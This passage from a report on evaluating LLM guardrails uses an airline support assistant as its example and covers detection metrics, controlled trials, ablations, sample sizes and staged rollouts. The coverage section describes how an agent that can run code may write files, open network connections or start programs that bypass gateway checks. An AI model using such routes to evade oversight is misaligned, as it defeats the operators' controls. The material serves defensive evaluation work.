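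However, the code counts accurate answers, not hallucinations, as the items to find. A recall of 1.00 means that every sentence from an accurate answer passed, and a precision of 0.97 means that 97% of the sentences that passed came from accurate answers. If 97% of all the sentences in the test came from accurate answers, a check that flagged nothing would get the same scores. The airline should ask a vendor for four raw counts: bad answers flagged, bad answers passed, good answers flagged, and good answers passed.

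### Trials with a control group

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled trials with real customers. The system, used at T-Tech, handles support cases by clicking through the company's software and writing replies. A second model, the critic, scores each action that could affect a customer. If the score reaches a threshold, the system carries out the action. Otherwise, it hands over to a member of staff.

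| Control group | Test group | Customers per group | Staff time per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Automation with the critic | 15,500 | 227 s → 139 s |
| Scripted chatbot | Automation with the critic | 77,000 | 125 s → 105 s |
| Automation, with staff confirming the last step | Automation without that confirmation | 17,000 | 188 s → 150 s |

In the first trial, staff time fell by 39% (95% confidence interval 35% to 42%), and the system completed 45% of sessions without staff. Graders who did not know which group a case came from found no significant change in correctness in any of the trials. The team reports a 25% saving in the third trial, but the times in the table imply 20%.

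None of these trials ran the automation without the critic, so they can't show what the critic contributed. The third trial comes closest to measuring the effect of a single check, because its groups differed only in whether a person had to approve the last step. Removing that approval saved time without a detectable loss of correctness. The approval may have prevented few errors, or the trial may have been too small to detect the ones it prevented.

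A large trial can also measure something other than the effect of guardrails. *Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a music assistant at NetEase Cloud Music with about a million users. Users with access to the assistant's new playlist feature spent over a minute more on playlists than users without it. The trial measured the value of the feature, and the team tested the assistant's checks separately.

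### Removing checks from a workflow

Melo's checks address requests that the model misinterprets. For example, it may interpret "Africa" as the continent instead of the song by Toto. One check looks up each song or artist in the catalogue. Instructions in the prompt then specify how the model should weigh the results, and a final check in code stops plans that are still based on weak evidence.

Wang and colleagues removed these layers one after another and ran each version three times on the same difficult requests.

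| Layers in place | Requests misidentified (± standard deviation) | Median time to understand / plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% ± 1.8 | 7.0 s / 7.9 s |
| Lookup | 13.4% ± 0.8 | 8.3 s / 8.9 s |
| Lookup and instructions | 10.8% ± 0.0 | 8.9 s / 9.2 s |
| All three | 9.6% ± 2.1 | 9.6 s / 9.7 s |

Together, the layers cut misidentified requests by 7.8 percentage points and added roughly four seconds. The evidence for the final check is weak. Its gain of 1.2 points is smaller than the variation between runs, and at least one of the three runs with all the layers appears to have done about as badly as the runs without that check. Most of the failures without any layers were empty results, not wrong songs, so only part of the improvement is a reduction in false identifications.

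The team also tested the assistant with and without a step that revises the search when it finds too little. This step ran in only 5.8% of sessions, yet the median delay across all sessions rose by 4.1 seconds. A step that runs so rarely should hardly change the median, so something else probably differed between the two tests, such as how busy the servers were. Alternating between the two versions request by request would have spread such differences evenly across both.

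### Steps in a sound evaluation

The airline could evaluate its own guardrails in eight steps.

1. *Define the outcomes.* Before seeing any results, staff write down what counts as a wrong answer, a completed task and a wrongful refusal.
2. *Measure a baseline.* They run the workflow without any checks, using the same model, settings and documents as in the full version.
3. *Remove each check in turn.* They take one check out of the full workflow, measure the outcomes and put it back before removing the next. If nothing changes when a check is missing, the other checks already catch its errors.
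4. *Use real requests.* These should include long conversations as well as single questions.
5. *Label both flagged and passed answers.* The people who label them should not know the check's verdict.
6. *Repeat the runs.* A single run can't show whether the same request gets the same result each time.
7. *Report intervals.* A fall from 4% to 2% means little if the interval for the difference includes zero.
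8. *Test again after changes.* A new model, prompt or set of documents can change both the errors and how well the checks detect them.

In *Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the consultancy Caylent describes using Amazon's grounding check on a chatbot for a legal services firm. The check worked well on short, isolated questions, but its scores fell as conversations got longer, even for well-grounded answers. Caylent doesn't give numbers for the drop. A test of single questions would have missed it.

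Staff feedback from daily work provides labels with little extra effort, but it mixes errors with matters of taste. Borovkov's team analysed 9,370 suggestions that staff had rejected and found that 37.2% of the rejections came from personal preferences or optional steps. The airline should give its staff separate buttons for "wrong" and "I would do it differently".

Privacy rules can prevent staff from reading any real conversations. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, studied this problem at Microsoft for guardrails that detect harmful requests. They used a separate model to estimate whether each guardrail decision was right, with labelled examples only from other datasets. For the weakest guardrail, the estimates were 84% accurate, compared with 58% from assuming every decision was right. For another guardrail, the most accurate method beat that assumption on only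 6 of 13 datasets. The airline could use such estimates to spot a problem, but they are too uneven to replace labels.

### Why passed answers need labels

The errors a check misses are all among the answers it passed. Staff naturally look at flagged answers first, because the software has already set them aside, but reviewing those answers measures only the check's precision.

In a hypothetical example, the check flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and staff who review those 1,000 find that 600 are wrong. The check's precision is 60%, but its recall is unknown because staff did not review the other 9,000 answers.

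| Wrong among the 9,000 passed answers | Errors missed | Recall | Error rate without the check | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 87% | 6.9% | 1% |
| 5% | 450 | 57% | 10.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 900 | 40% | 15% | 10% |

To find out which row applies, staff can label a random sample of the passed answers. If 5 out of 500 are wrong, the first row is the best estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, which puts recall between 74% and 95%.

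Staff should not pool the two samples, because passed answers are nine times as common as flagged ones. If they labelled 500 of each and found 300 errors among the flagged answers and 5 among the passed ones, the pooled error rate would be 30.5%, but the real rate would be 6.9%.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Errors are usually rare, so a comparison needs many cases to detect a difference. Suppose the error rate is p₁ without the check and p₂ with it. The number of labelled answers needed in each group is roughly

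n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 reflects two common choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. For error rates of 4% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

| Error rate without the check | Error rate with it | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 190 |
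| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,320 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |

With only 200 answers per group, the airline would expect about eight errors without the check and four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Asking 190 questions six times each also gives 1,140 answers, but they contain less information than answers to 1,140 different questions, because the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Messages from the same customer aren't independent either, because a customer may rephrase a question that the check blocked. A live trial should therefore assign customers to groups rather than individual messages.

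### Coverage

A check can only catch errors in what it examines, so its overall recall depends on its coverage, the share of answers or actions it examines. If violations are spread evenly across examined and unexamined items, overall recall is coverage multiplied by recall on the examined items. For example, a gate that examines half of the actions and catches 90% of the violations among them catches 45% of all violations.

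Most evaluations cover only the items that a check received. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured coverage, meaning how much of what an agent does reaches a check. They identified 15 routes by which an AI agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of checks, including one with no checks. A common arrangement is a gateway, a program that inspects calls between the agent and its tools. But an agent that can run code may write a file, open a network connection or start another program without going through the gateway.

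In their test, software replayed 15 fixed actions, seven of them tool calls. An independent sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, recorded what actually happened. The researchers compared the sensor's records with each check's own log. Before each run, the software confirmed that the check refused a forbidden action, because a check that had not started would otherwise look like one with poor coverage.

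Together, a gateway and the permission checks built into the agent's software checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. A check in the kernel examined seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls, so combining the two arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

Toyoda and colleagues analyzed the 15 routes and concluded that five avoid every arrangement of checks outside the kernel. They tested only four of the routes, so most of the analysis remains untested. A kernel check also has less information about each action. It can detect that a program opened a file, but not which tool call or customer request led to it. A check may also examine an action and still make the wrong decision, which *guardscope* does not measure.

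An assistant that can only look up, change and cancel bookings has few ways to bypass a policy gate. The airline could check this by comparing the booking system's record of changes with the gate's log. Any change that the assistant made but the gate did not record bypassed the gate. The airline should repeat the comparison if it later lets the assistant run code.

Checks on text can also have gaps. Microsoft Azure's detector could not process some long sources, and some answers never reach DoorDash's LLM judge.

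### Results that have gone out of date

In June 2026, NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Guardrails still showed test results from June 2023 to March 2024, which NVIDIA calls preliminary. The tests cover models such as text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, mostly on samples of a few hundred items or fewer. They are better designed than many newer tests, since several measure how often good items are wrongly blocked as well as how often bad ones are caught. But they can't show how the toolkit performs with a model from 2026.

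The same results show how much changing the model can matter. NVIDIA had two closely related models judge whether answers were grounded in a source.

| Judge | Invented answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 69% | 8% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 89% | 24% |

An airline that switched from the first judge to the second would catch more errors but wrongly flag three times as many good answers. If it kept citing the old test results, it would miss both changes. Published results should therefore include the model, the guardrail version and the test date.

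### Silent and staged trials

Full evaluations are slow and expensive. Distinguishing a 4% error rate from a 2% one requires labeling about 2,280 answers, which takes 152 hours at four minutes each. Testing five versions of the workflow takes several times as long, and the provider may release a new model before the airline has finished.

A silent trial needs less work. The check runs on live answers and records its verdicts, but the software still delivers every answer. Staff then label samples of flagged and passed answers and calculate what customers would have received if the check had been active. The results with and without the check come from the same answers, so chance differences between two groups of customers don't affect the comparison. In the example with 10,000 answers, labelling 500 flagged and 500 passed answers would take about 67 hours.

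The silent trial can't show what happens after a flag. Retries may produce new errors, and customers who get a standard reply may ask again or phone. The airline can measure these effects in a small live trial after the silent one. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system that sends a new version a small share of live traffic, for instance 10%, while the old version handles the rest. If the new version's results get worse, the system automatically switches back to the old one. With 2,000 conversations a day, a 10% share would give the airline 1,140 cases in about six days.

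Simulating customers can reveal many problems before a live trial. At DoorDash, a language model plays the customer, and Warne and colleagues can run more than 200 conversations in under five minutes. The team compares LLM judges' verdicts with human labels before using the judges to assess the results. The simulated customers are based on past conversations, so they may not ask what future customers will ask. DoorDash still compares each change with the existing version on live traffic before adopting it.

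Borovkov and colleagues built evaluation into the rollout of their system. The system first only recorded how staff handled cases, then suggested actions for staff to accept or correct. Next, it acted by itself but left the last step to a person, and finally it completed whole cases. Each stage produced labels for the next as part of normal work, and the system could automate a new process within two weeks. If quality fell for one type of request, the system returned that type to the stage where staff approve each important action.

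Small live trials are least useful for rare but serious errors. If the airline's assistant made no wrongful cancellations in 1,140 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 380. At 2,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean about five wrongful cancellations a day. The airline should therefore keep the customer's confirmation button even after a successful trial.
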